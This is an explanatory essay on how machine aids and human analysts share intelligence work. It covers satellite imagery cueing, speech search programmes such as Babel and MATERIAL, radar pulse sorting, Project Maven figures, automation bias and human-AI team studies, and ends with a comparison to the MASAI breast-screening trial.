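A multimodal model, which accepts pictures and text together, could at least attempt everything the analyst contributes in the garrison example. A user could give it all the pictures since 3 March, a year of observations and the commander's question. A detector that only draws boxes can't use most of that.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. He described systems that help draft reports, find patterns and test conclusions. Kalweit's analysts were more selective. They welcomed alternative explanations for what they saw, but she expected friction if a machine interpreted it for them.

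Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, thinks the limit is more basic. She says the core of analysts' work is detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, deciding between competing interpretations, judging confidence, bringing out dissent and building consensus. She argues that AI can't think, and adds that a language model asked whether it can reason will reply that it generates patterns but not new knowledge. That reply is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself depends heavily on what people have written about models and on how developers trained it to reply. Testing what it does with pictures would be better.

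Confirming detections and naming common vehicles are the easiest contributions to test, and probably the easiest to automate, because they have correct answers and plenty of labelled examples. Testing judgements about what is absent or normal requires a series of images of one place. A test of spotting decoys should ask "What has changed, and does it matter?" rather than "Are any of these howitzers decoys?", because the second question raises the possibility of decoys, and thinking of that possibility is the hard part.

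Suppose a model took such a test on 40 sets of garrison pictures, ten of them with decoys. It correctly flags eight of those ten sets but also flags six of the 30 ordinary ones. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The false alarms are a bigger problem. If decoys appear in one set in a thousand, only about one alert in 250 would be right, and analysts would soon stop reading them.

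The same model could still be useful if an analyst consulted it when decoys were more likely. If a long absence had raised the chance of decoys to one in five, half of its warnings would be correct.

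## How is the work shared on speech, text and radio signals?

Recorded speech takes longer to check than imagery. An imagery analyst can see a detection and the picture under it together, but an hour of phone calls takes about an hour to hear, and the listener must know the language. Software therefore does more of the work before a person gets involved, and that person often starts from a machine-generated text of the call.

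### From an intercepted call to a gist

Suppose a receiver near the naval port collects 2,000 calls a day, averaging three minutes each, for a total of 100 hours of audio. The agency has three linguists, analysts who know the language, and each can listen closely for about four hours a day. Together they can hear 12 of the 100 hours, and software largely determines which ones.

1. Language identification software scores each call against the languages it knows and sends the call to the matching speech recogniser. If it picks the wrong language, the wrong recogniser will usually still produce words.
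2. Speech-to-text software turns the audio into a transcript.
3. Keyword search finds words that analysts have listed, such as "fuel" or the name of a frigate.
4. Machine translation puts the transcript into English for readers who don't know the language.
5. Ranking software orders the calls by how likely they are to matter.
6. A linguist listens to the calls at the top of the list and writes a full transcript or a gist, which is a short English summary of what the speakers said.

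Not every chain uses every step, since an analyst who knows the language doesn't need the translation. But losses still compound from step to step, as they do in imagery. If language identification is right for 95% of the important calls, keyword search finds 60% of those, and 80% of the calls it finds rank high enough for a linguist to hear, linguists will hear about 46% of the important calls.

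### Searching a language that few analysts know

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a programme called Babel in 2011 to make keyword search work in languages with little data. Harper's *Babel Program* describes the problem it was meant to solve. An agency acquires thousands of hours of speech in a language that has suddenly become important, but few of its analysts understand the language and nobody has built speech software for it. About 330 languages have more than a million speakers, and researchers had studied only a few of them.

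For each language, about 2,000 volunteers phoned a friend from homes, streets, bars and moving cars. Research teams practised on several languages and then had to build a system for a "surprise" language. The time allowed fell from four weeks in the first year to one week in the last, and the share of training recordings with transcripts fell from all to half.

In Harper's account, an analyst types a word in the foreign language and the software returns the excerpts that seem to contain it. The analyst listens to check that the word is there and, depending on the words around it, may listen to the rest of the call.

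The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, scored the systems. NIST's *Draft KWS16 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2016) gives the formula:

score = 1 − (P_miss + β × P_FA)

P_miss is the share of a keyword's real occurrences that the software misses. P_FA is the number of false detections divided by the number of chances to make one, which NIST sets at roughly one per second of speech. NIST averages both over all the keywords. A perfect system scores 1, a system that returns nothing scores 0, and one with too many false alarms scores below zero. The weight β comes from a second formula:

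β = (C / V) × (1 / Pr − 1)

C is the cost of a false detection, set at 0.1, and V is the value of a correct one, set at 1. Pr is the assumed chance that a keyword occurs in any given second, set at 1 in 10,000. β is therefore 0.1 × 9,999, or 999.9.

Despite its size, that number implies that one more find is worth only a modest amount of an analyst's time. Ten hours of speech contain 36,000 seconds, so each false detection takes about 0.028 off a keyword's score. If the speakers say the keyword four times, each miss takes off 0.25. A system can therefore return up to nine false detections to catch one more real use of the keyword without lowering its score. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to reject each false detection, one more find is worth about four and a half minutes of listening. An agency with more linguists could set C at 0.05, and the same find would then be worth nine minutes.

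The penalty for a miss also depends on how common the word is. Each miss counts as much as 36 false alarms if the speakers say the keyword only once, but slightly less than one false alarm if they say it forty times. The software should therefore report a rare word on much weaker evidence than a common one. This seems right for intelligence work, since missing one of forty mentions of "ship" does little harm, but missing the only mention of a particular officer could do a great deal.

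Babel's minimum score was 0.3. A system could reach it by finding half of all keyword occurrences, which scores 0.5, and losing 0.2 to false alarms. For a keyword spoken four times in ten hours, the system would return two correct excerpts and about seven false ones. An analyst could check all nine in under five minutes instead of listening for ten hours, but would miss the other two occurrences.

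Rubino writes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that the programme's last phase also required a word error rate of 50% or less. This rate is the number of words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Rubino says the teams proved that an effective keyword search can be built in one week.

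NIST's rules barred people from listening to the test audio, so Babel's scores measure the results linguists would receive, not how well they would handle them. NIST also accepted only exact matches, so a different grammatical form of the keyword counted as a false alarm. In a language such as Turkish, where a noun can take many endings, an analyst has to know the language well enough to list the likely forms.

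### When the reader doesn't know the language

Babel was designed on the assumption that someone at the end could understand the excerpt. IARPA's next programme, MATERIAL, which began in 2017, was designed without that assumption. IARPA's *Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)* describes the aim as "monolingual triage of multilingual datasets". An analyst types a question in English, and the software searches foreign text and speech and returns short English summaries that show why each document seems relevant. An English speaker can then decide which documents should go to a linguist.

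*Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes SARAL, a MATERIAL system from the University of Southern California. SARAL estimates the probability that each English word is relevant to each foreign sentence, rather than searching a single translation of each document, which may use "port" where the analyst typed "harbour". It draws on several translation systems, tables of word translations and a neural network trained on paired sentences. For speech, it can also use the recogniser's alternative words, weighted by how likely each one was.

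SARAL then combines the sentences' probabilities. If two sentences each have a 40% chance of matching "fuel", the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. If the query also requires "frigate", and the document has a 50% chance of matching that, the document's probability of matching both is 0.64 × 0.5, or 32%.

NIST's *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (2021) uses the same kind of score as Babel but counts documents instead of seconds, with β set at 40. If ten documents in a collection of 10,000 are relevant to a query, each miss lowers the score by 0.1 and each false alarm lowers it by 0.004, so one miss equals 25 false alarms. SARAL returns the number of documents that it calculates will give the best expected score. In this example it should return anything with more than about a 4% chance of being relevant, and the reader would see many irrelevant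 documents. NIST expected the real user to adjust the threshold to get fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

The summaries are meant to help readers reject false alarms with little effort. For this stage, NIST raised β from 40 to 600 for two of the last three languages to encourage teams to write summaries that help readers reject more of them. An invented example shows why 40 was too low. The software returns eight of the ten relevant documents and 30 false alarms. After reading the summaries, the reader rejects 20 of the false alarms and, by mistake, one relevant document.

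| | Relevant documents kept | False alarms kept | Score, β = 40 | Score, β = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading summaries | 8 of 10 | 30 | 0.68 | −1.00 |
| After reading summaries | 7 of 10 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The summaries more than halved the number of documents a linguist would have to work through, but they lowered the score at β = 40. A team could have scored higher at that weight with summaries that made every document look relevant. At β = 600, the reader's work counts heavily. The right weight depends on how many linguists are free and how bad it would be to miss a document.

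Summaries can only narrow the search results. Rubino points out in *MATERIAL* that, as with any serial review, they can't recover relevant documents the search missed.

In the final phase's search tests, at β = 40, SARAL scored 0.785 to 0.850 on text in Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian, and 0.719 to 0.795 on speech. The two other teams that Agarwal and colleagues list also scored lower on speech than on text in every language. Recognition errors probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it, because the text and speech documents were different. The scores leave out mistakes in language identification, which NIST had stopped testing by then.

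The people who judged the summaries were English speakers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could reject a document whose summary was plainly about something else, but they were much less likely to catch a translation error. If the software wrongly translates a word as "missile", the search finds the document, the summary quotes the sentence about a missile, and the reader accepts it. The summary is not an independent check on the search, because both rely on the same mistranslation. MATERIAL's results therefore don't measure how often a working analyst would be misled.

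### What a transcript hides

A transcript takes the place of the recording, whereas a picture stays on the screen when a frigate detector draws a box on it. The audio may be one click away, but a reader has little reason to play it when the text makes sense. Audio is also hard to browse. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that a person can easily skim a ranked list of texts but that skimming audio can take longer, and that speech translation is less accurate than text translation.

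Suppose a caller says, "The ship will not sail before Thursday night." The recogniser gives the fourth word a 55% chance of being "now" and a 45% chance of being "not". The transcript shows only the likelier word, so it reads, "The ship will now sail before Thursday night." One word in eight is wrong, an error rate of 12.5%, which would be excellent by Babel's standard. Writing "a ship" instead of "the ship" would produce the same error rate but barely change the meaning.

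Some languages make this kind of error easier. Harper's slides give the Turkish word *gelmezseler*, "if they did not come", in which the syllable *mez* carries the negation. *BaltiVoice* (2026) reports on a recogniser for Balti, a language of the western Himalayas. Most of its remaining errors were single characters at the ends of words, where suffixes mark tense and case, so one wrong character can change the grammatical meaning. Other errors were harmless confusions between letters that look alike. The final error rate of 24.78% therefore overstates the effect of the letter confusions and understates the effect of the suffix errors.

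Even a perfect transcript can leave out differences in pronunciation that change a word's meaning. According to Harper's slides, the Tagalog word *aso* means "dog" with a long first vowel and "smoke" with a short one, and normal spelling doesn't show the difference. A linguist listening to the speech would hear it, while someone reading the transcript would have to guess the meaning from the rest of the sentence, and usually could.

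Names cause trouble because many don't appear in the training data. In MATERIAL's early tests, about 10% of the queries used words missing from the English training text. If a frigate's name wasn't in a speech recogniser's training data, the recogniser tends to output similar-sounding words it was trained on. An analyst who searches for the name finds nothing and may conclude that nobody mentioned the ship.

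Software can also fail completely in ways that someone who doesn't read the language may not notice. Before the Balti researchers adapted it, a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 159% on their recordings, because it added words nobody had said. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) tested 100 combinations of model and language and found 21 in which less than a tenth of the output was in the right alphabet. The usual error rate doesn't reveal this, since a wrong word counts the same in any alphabet. But a search typed in Georgian letters will find nothing in a Georgian call that the software has transcribed in another script.

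Recognisers also do worse on some speakers than on others. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023) reports that a Google model got about 24% of words wrong for Colombian speakers of Spanish and 37% for Puerto Ricans. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but where one exists, people whose speech the software handles badly will turn up less often in searches, and an analyst may think they talk about a subject, such as ships, less than they do.

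An analyst who doesn't know the language can judge whether the English is sensible but not whether it is right. The quickest protection is to have a linguist listen to the sentence that a report depends on. If 30 items a day rest on machine translation and each check takes two minutes, the checks take a linguist one hour a day. The software could also show the rejected word whenever two candidates are close, so that the reader sees "now (or not)" and knows to ask. Neither measure recovers calls that the search missed, so linguists also have to listen to a random sample of the calls that software ranked low, using the same arithmetic as for an audit of discarded detections.

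### Text inside an imagery agency

Text work takes up much of the day even at NGA, an agency known for imagery. In a year-long study, NGA staff reported that reading and writing text, including research, document review and report writing, occupied up to 80% of their average workflow. That figure is a maximum, so the typical share is unknown. The staff also estimated it themselves, and NGA hoped the study would draw attention to what text software could save. Even if the true share is half that, faster object detection can speed up only part of an analyst's work.

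The agency's best-documented text tools deal with safety at sea. The Source Maritime Automated Processing System (S-MAPS), which started in early 2022, sorts incoming messages about incidents and helps staff prepare warnings to ships. NGA first reported that it had halved processing time. In 2025 Whitworth put the reduction at about 65%, and said the agency's maritime safety office was categorising 1,100 automated messages a day and making 35% fewer data entry errors. Assuming a person needed three minutes per message, 1,100 messages would take 55 hours a day, and a 65% reduction would bring that down to about 19.

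A second tool, Analyst Assisted Safety of Navigation, gathers text and imagery about ports and picks out changes to their facilities. Whitworth said it had cut data preparation time by 90%. As with Maven, these are the agency's own figures. The count of data entry errors is more useful than the time saving alone, but it covers mistakes such as a mistyped position. It wouldn't include a message about a drifting mine that the software had filed as routine, which is the error a ship's captain would care about most.

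In *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) interviewed analysts in several roles, including signals and language analysts, and repeatedly heard that they too had more information than they could take in. Finished reports sometimes sat in a database because notifications never reached the people who needed them, and analysts made up for this by phoning one another. This suggests that a linguist's gist can go unread, though the findings are preliminary and the interviews weren't about machine processing.

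### Sorting radar pulses

Radars and other transmitters give off signals with no words to translate, so the work is sorting and matching. A radar usually sends short pulses at regular intervals. A receiver near a busy port picks up pulses from dozens of radars mixed together. It records each pulse's arrival time, frequency, length, strength and, if it can, direction.

Software then separates the mixture into one train of pulses per radar, which engineers call deinterleaving. Frequency and direction do much of the work. The hard case is two similar radars on ships moored side by side. Suppose the pulses arrive at these times, in millionths of a second:

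0, 250, 950, 1000, 1650, 2000, 2350, 3000, 3050

The gaps between neighbouring pulses look random, but when the software compares every pulse with every later one, it finds a gap of 700 four times and gaps of 1000 and 1400 three times each. The gap of 1400 is two gaps of 700. That leaves two radars, one with a pulse every 700 (250, 950, 1650, 2350, 3050) and the other with a pulse every 1000 (0, 1000, 2000, 3000).

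Next, the software compares each pulse train with a library of known emitters. Each entry lists the ranges of frequencies, pulse lengths and pulse intervals that a type of radar uses. An entry often has several sets of ranges because a radar transmits differently when it searches than when it tracks a target. A match normally identifies a type of radar, not a particular ship. A match to a navigation radar sold to thousands of fishing boats is little evidence that the ship is a frigate, while a match to a naval fire-control radar is much stronger evidence.

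The width of the ranges acts as a threshold. If the ranges are narrow, the software labels a known radar that has drifted slightly as unknown, and specialists waste time investigating it. If they are wide, the software may label a new radar as a known one, and no specialist ever looks at it. SAIP's classifier had the same weakness when it labeled Humvees as targets.

When nothing matches, a specialist goes back to the recorded signal to rule out ordinary explanations before anyone reports a new radar. The software may have merged two radars or split one. A radar that alternates gaps of 900 and 1,100, for example, sends pulses at 0, 900, 2,000, 2,900 and 4,000. Software that looks for steady intervals can mistake this for two radars, each with a gap of 2,000, at the same frequency and in the same direction. A specialist would find that coincidence suspicious and check whether the pulses come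 from one radar. The cause could also be an echo off a building, a fault in the receiver, or a known radar in a mode that its navy had kept for wartime.

If none of these fits, the specialist can ask for an image of the place the signal came from, and an imagery analyst may find an unfamiliar antenna on a frigate's mast. The specialist then describes the new emitter and adds it to the library, after which software can recognise it without help. Armed forces guard these libraries closely, because an enemy who knew what one contained could change its radars to avoid a match. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often the software mistakes a new radar for a known one.

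## Do analysts with machine cues do better than either alone?

Most published experiments on how people read imagery with machine cues compare a cued reader with an uncued one. Very few also measure the software working alone, which is needed to tell whether the combination does better than either alone.

### Finding a missile launcher in radar images

US forces had no evidence that they had destroyed a single Iraqi mobile Scud launcher in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Air Force then looked for ways to find such launchers faster. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (1997), by See, Davis and Kuperman, tested whether cues would help people spot a launcher in images from a fighter aircraft's radar.

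The twelve volunteers came from organisations at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in earlier studies with similar images. Each looked at 180 images twice, once with cues and once without. Every image contained a Scud launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. For the cues, software drew boxes around the four spots that stood out most from their surroundings, using the same kind of brightness test as SAIP. The volunteers clicked on whatever they thought was the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They could ignore the boxes or turn them off.

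Participants found the launcher 79% of the time both with and without cues, and correct answers took about five and a half seconds either way. Only confidence changed, from an average of 4.1 without cues to 4.4 with them. See and colleagues count this as a benefit, since crews have to act on their decisions. For an intelligence report it looks more like a drawback, because commanders rely on the analyst's stated confidence, and here it rose while accuracy stayed the same.

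See and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which comes from signal detection theory. The theory separates how well a reader can tell targets from other objects from how willing the reader is to call something a target. The usual formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose one analyst accepts 90% of real targets and 30% of non-targets. That gives 1.28 + 0.52, or a d′ of 1.8. A stricter analyst who accepts 56% of real targets and 5% of non-targets also has a d′ of 1.8. The two are equally good at telling targets apart and have set different private thresholds. If cues only made a reader more willing to say yes, the hit rate would rise but d′ would not.

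The launcher was always present in this experiment, so See and colleagues calculated d′ from how often people chose correctly among the three vehicles. d′ was 1.8 both with and without cues. The background had a much larger effect, with d′ falling from 2.7 on open ground to 1.0 among scattered trees.

The averages hid differences between images. In a third of them, all four boxes were on background clutter.

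| What the boxes covered | Launcher found | Time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown (all 180 images) | 79% | 5.5 seconds |
| Only clutter | 71% | 8.3 seconds |
| Launcher, truck and clutter | 80% | 5.0 seconds |
| All three vehicles and clutter | 88% | 4.2 seconds |

See and colleagues concluded that a cueing system whose boxes are all wrong is worse than none. That may be true, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because each of the last three rows covers a different 60 images, and they compared each row with the uncued average for all 180. On open ground, people found the launcher every time when the boxes were all wrong and only 86% of the time when all three vehicles had boxes. Bad cues are unlikely to have helped, so the sets of images probably differed in difficulty. A launcher too dim for the software may also be hard for a person to see. Comparing results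 on each set of 60 with and without cues would have separated the effect of the cues from that of the images.

Earlier laboratory studies, which See and colleagues review, were more favourable to cues. In a 1986 radar study, the chance of marking the right target was 67% without cues, 90% with cues that gave one false alarm per image, and 67% with cues that gave three. In a 1997 study, cues improved accuracy, but decisions took about 25% longer, perhaps because people needed time to look up the software's supporting information. In another experiment, giving readers the three closest matches for each object was the best form of help when the software was accurate and the worst when it wasn't.

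See and colleagues found that cues tended to help when the software detected at least 70% of targets with no more than four false alarms per image. Their own software detected 67%, with three or four false alarms. By that standard, a SAIP screen with dozens of false cues probably would not have helped much.

### Learning how to run the test

Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, addressed the problem that weakens the 1997 result. They argued that a test must separate the effect of the software's help from everything else that affects an analyst's reading. They described a demonstration that produced procedures for comparing assisted with unassisted reading and checked the measures and software used in the comparison. The demonstration tested the evaluation method more than the value of cueing.

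Canada's defence research agency built a platform for testing target recognition. *Development of an ATR Workbench for SAR Imagery* (English, Rawlinson and Sandirasegaram, 2002) explains that, without a theory of target recognition, nobody could predict how software would perform in new conditions, so it had to be tried in them. On the platform, either a person or software could select a target, turn it to a standard orientation and classify it. Researchers could therefore automate one step at a time and see which changes helped analysts.

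That is a good design for studying a hand-off, but English and colleagues didn't publish a trial with analysts. Their published results were for detectors and classifiers, and they tested the classifiers on public radar images of military vehicles.

### Searching for missile sites in China

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), from the University of Missouri, is the best-known public test of cued satellite search. It compared students searching satellite pictures by eye with people checking a neural network's suggestions. A surface-to-air missile site usually has four to six launch pads around a central point, so it can be 200 metres or more across and is much easier to recognise from above than a single vehicle.

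The study area covered about 90,000 km² of land on the coast opposite Taiwan and held 16 known or newly confirmed missile sites. Three students searched all of it by eye. They had several hundred hours of experience in mapping from imagery, but none with missile sites. They took 42, 62 and 77 hours, and the slowest found the most sites.

The researchers trained the network on 94 pictures of sites elsewhere in China, which they shifted, flipped and rotated to make about 890,000 training examples. The network scanned 19.7 million overlapping squares of the study area and flagged about 9,300. A second program grouped neighbouring flags into 2,079 candidate places, about 0.15% of the area. Six people accepted or rejected each candidate on a simple web page. Four were novices who had never analysed such imagery. The other two each had at least 1,000 hours of experience, and one of them was a co-author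 of the study.

| | Searched by eye (3 students) | Checked candidates (4 novices) | Checked candidates (2 experienced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 60 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sites found, of 16 | 12, 14 and 15 | 11, 14, 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 |
| False sites accepted, in total | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| F1 score | 90.0% | 89.9% | 96.8% |

F1 combines recall and precision into one number, which falls sharply if either is low. After adjusting for a small part of the area that the network hadn't searched, Marcum and colleagues found that the novices matched the students' accuracy about 80 times faster.

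The speed-up is large enough that most objections would not overturn it. The machine took about 13 hours to process the area and nearly a day to train, but no analyst had to wait at a screen during that time. The accuracy figures are much less certain. With 16 sites, one extra find changes recall by six percentage points. Different people did the two kinds of search, so the comparison also reflects differences between the searchers. Marcum and colleagues were confident that there were no other sites because several searches agreed, but every search could have missed a well-hidden site.

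The novices contributed a great deal even though they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate. Only 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real. Counting each novice's decisions separately, they rejected all but three of more than 8,000 false candidates and accepted 55 of the 60 real ones. One novice made four of the five misses.

All six reviewers missed the same site because the grouping program removed it before they could see it. The network had flagged the site with 99.999% confidence, but in only one square, and the program treated single flags as errors. Neither a better network nor more careful reviewers would have prevented the loss, because it came from a rule applied between the two.

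The same group has since replaced its 2017 method. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), they trained networks to find parts of a site as well as the whole, and combined the detections according to their locations, because a launch pad with others around it is stronger evidence than one alone. This improves the ranking of candidates, but they tested the software's list and didn't repeat the comparison between people with and without the software.

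### Soldiers and Maven

The most quoted comparison for Project Maven comes from Bloomberg in 2024, which the news platform Nordot relayed. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software, and 30% in snow.

These numbers are for soldiers alone and software alone. The public accounts don't report how often soldiers who had Maven's suggestions were right. If soldiers and software made unrelated mistakes, at least one would be right about 94% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise which one. The accounts also don't give the number of images or the number of wrongly named objects, and a detection rate means little without a false-alarm figure.

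Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an early Defense One report that Maven's first algorithm reached about 80% accuracy within a week of its combat trials. That figure was for people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, so the later 60% doesn't mean Maven got worse.

Maven's developers have replaced both models, and Maven Smart System now includes language models too. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes people validating the labels that Maven's recognition software puts on images. It says the system speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigour, but gives no accuracy figures. The US Army's account, *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published on DVIDS, likewise reports "significant, tangible benefits" in speed and decision quality but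 gives no measurements.

The claim that 20 people matched a 2003 cell of more than 2,000 has a clearer origin. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the measure as artillery firing efficiency, which depends on how quickly a unit can connect a target to a gun as well as on how well the image is interpreted. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which software suggested a target, soldiers confirmed that it was a disused tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the links worked, but an error rate can't be calculated from one tank.

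### Trusting the boxes too much or too little

Automation bias can lead a reader to accept a false detection, or to miss a target because the software didn't flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students do monitoring tasks in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. The students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even though other instruments contradicted it. On the monitoring tasks, students without the aid did better.

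Professional skill reduces the problem but does not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. A suggested rating is a stronger cue than a box around a possible frigate, but Maven's software also labels what it finds.

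Analysts can also make the opposite error, under-use, by rejecting or ignoring good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people discounted the AI's advice when it was right. Under-use is easy to mistake for careful checking, so an agency needs to know how often the rejected detections were real.

The same analyst can make both errors on the same day. They may accept clear, high-scoring boxes without much thought and dismiss low-scoring ones because most of them are wrong. Dismissing low-scoring boxes is reasonable on average, but the analyst will also dismiss the few that mark frigates under netting.

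Rare targets make misses more likely even without software. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among overlapping objects, much as an airport screener looks through a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had got used to saying no, and in signal detection theory, much of the increase would count as a shift in their private threshold, not necessarily a decline in eyesight or attention.

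Cueing should help with this because it concentrates the targets in the boxes, but it also removes most of them from everything else. In the earlier example of a million objects, 0.1% of the objects were real targets, but only 0.025% of the discards were. An analyst who searches outside the boxes is therefore looking for something four times rarer, and has reason to expect nothing there.

The 1997 launcher experiment couldn't detect this effect because the volunteers knew that every image held a launcher. They chose where to click but never had to decide whether to stop looking. In real work, stopping too soon is probably one of the main ways analysts miss targets.

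### What the combined experiments show

Many of these effects might cancel out or depend on the task. A meta-analysis, which pools results from many experiments, can show whether there is a general pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

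Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, where g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. In most of these experiments, giving people AI helped them, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better using only the stronger of the two.

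The result depended heavily on which was stronger.

| Who did better alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| The person | +0.46 |
| The AI | −0.54 |

In one experiment, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task but not on another, although the interface was the same and the AI was 73% accurate on both. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people are better at judging when to overrule the software on tasks they are already good at.

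If this pattern holds for satellite images, the 2024 Maven figures suggest that combining soldiers and software would improve accuracy. Soldiers scored 84% and the software 60%, and people also did better than software on the bird pictures. But the pattern also implies that a person could make the results worse once the software becomes better than people at naming tanks. An agency might then keep a reviewer who lowers accuracy, and its statistics would not show the problem as long as it compared the team only with analysts who had no software.

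The average may not apply directly to imagery chains. In more than 95% of the cases, a person received the AI's answer and made the final decision on the same question, whereas an imagery chain divides the work. Only three of the experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task people and AI would do, and these showed a small gain (0.22) that could easily be due to chance. Combinations also did worse at choosing between set options than at producing something, such as a text, and checking a machine-drawn box is closer to the first. The experiments varied a great deal, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect either way among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

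In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, meaning models that write text or make pictures (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents did the searching, reading and calculation for 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from far fewer results because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and used a second model as an auditor, and they say larger independent checks are still needed.

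Newer models therefore haven't removed the pattern, at least on average. Gains were larger where people and AI handled different parts of the task, and where the AI explained its answer, although explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 review. These links come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could be the cause. The update covers only generative AI, not simple classifiers, so it provides little evidence about software that draws boxes on satellite pictures.

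Some recent human-machine teams have outperformed both the person and the machine. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard ordering formula made a recommendation, a language model revised it and a person decided how much stock to buy. The team scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of the alternatives, at 0.484. The person in the comparison also had the formula's recommendation. Stock managers usually find out soon whether they ordered too much, so they have a chance to learn when to trust the software, but an analyst at a garrison may never find out whether a judgment was right.

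*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) is a theoretical paper whose variables include how much the person's errors overlap with the machine's and how well each can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A frigate under netting is a bad case on both counts, because the analyst and the model may both miss it, and an apparently empty pier gives neither a reason for low confidence.

### What breast screening can tell an imagery agency

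Breast-cancer screening is the closest large test of this kind of hand-off. Radiologists read huge numbers of X-rays, few of which show cancer, software can score every image first, and misses have serious consequences. In much of Europe two radiologists read each examination, so saving time also matters a great deal to screening programmes.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, software scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring pictures. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the follow-up in 2026.

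| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without more false alarms. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings is small enough to be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method wasn't appreciably worse, and it did.

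This is much stronger evidence than anything public on satellite imagery. Working professionals read real cases, and researchers randomly assigned women to each method and counted the misses afterwards. It supports using a machine's score to decide which cases get a second reader. An imagery agency could do the same at its most important sites by having one analyst read each image in full and a second read the highest-scoring ones.

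The MASAI result doesn't support letting software discard pictures unseen, because a radiologist still read every examination, whereas the Missouri reviewers saw 0.15% of the study area and Maven's users see what passes its threshold. MASAI also made its comparison with double reading, and a chain with one analyst per picture has no second reader whose time could be saved.

Other differences make the intelligence case harder. Breast X-rays are taken on standard machines in standard positions, and screening programmes have large archives of past cases with known outcomes. Satellite pictures vary with weather, angle and season. Armies, unlike tumours, can learn what the software looks for and buy netting and inflatable howitzers to fool it. Missed cancers also tend to become apparent within a couple of years, which let the Swedish researchers count them, but a missed launcher may drive away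 without anyone learning it was there.

For ethical reasons, MASAI also had no group in which software worked alone. It shows that radiologists with AI can match or beat two radiologists without it, but not whether they beat the AI alone.

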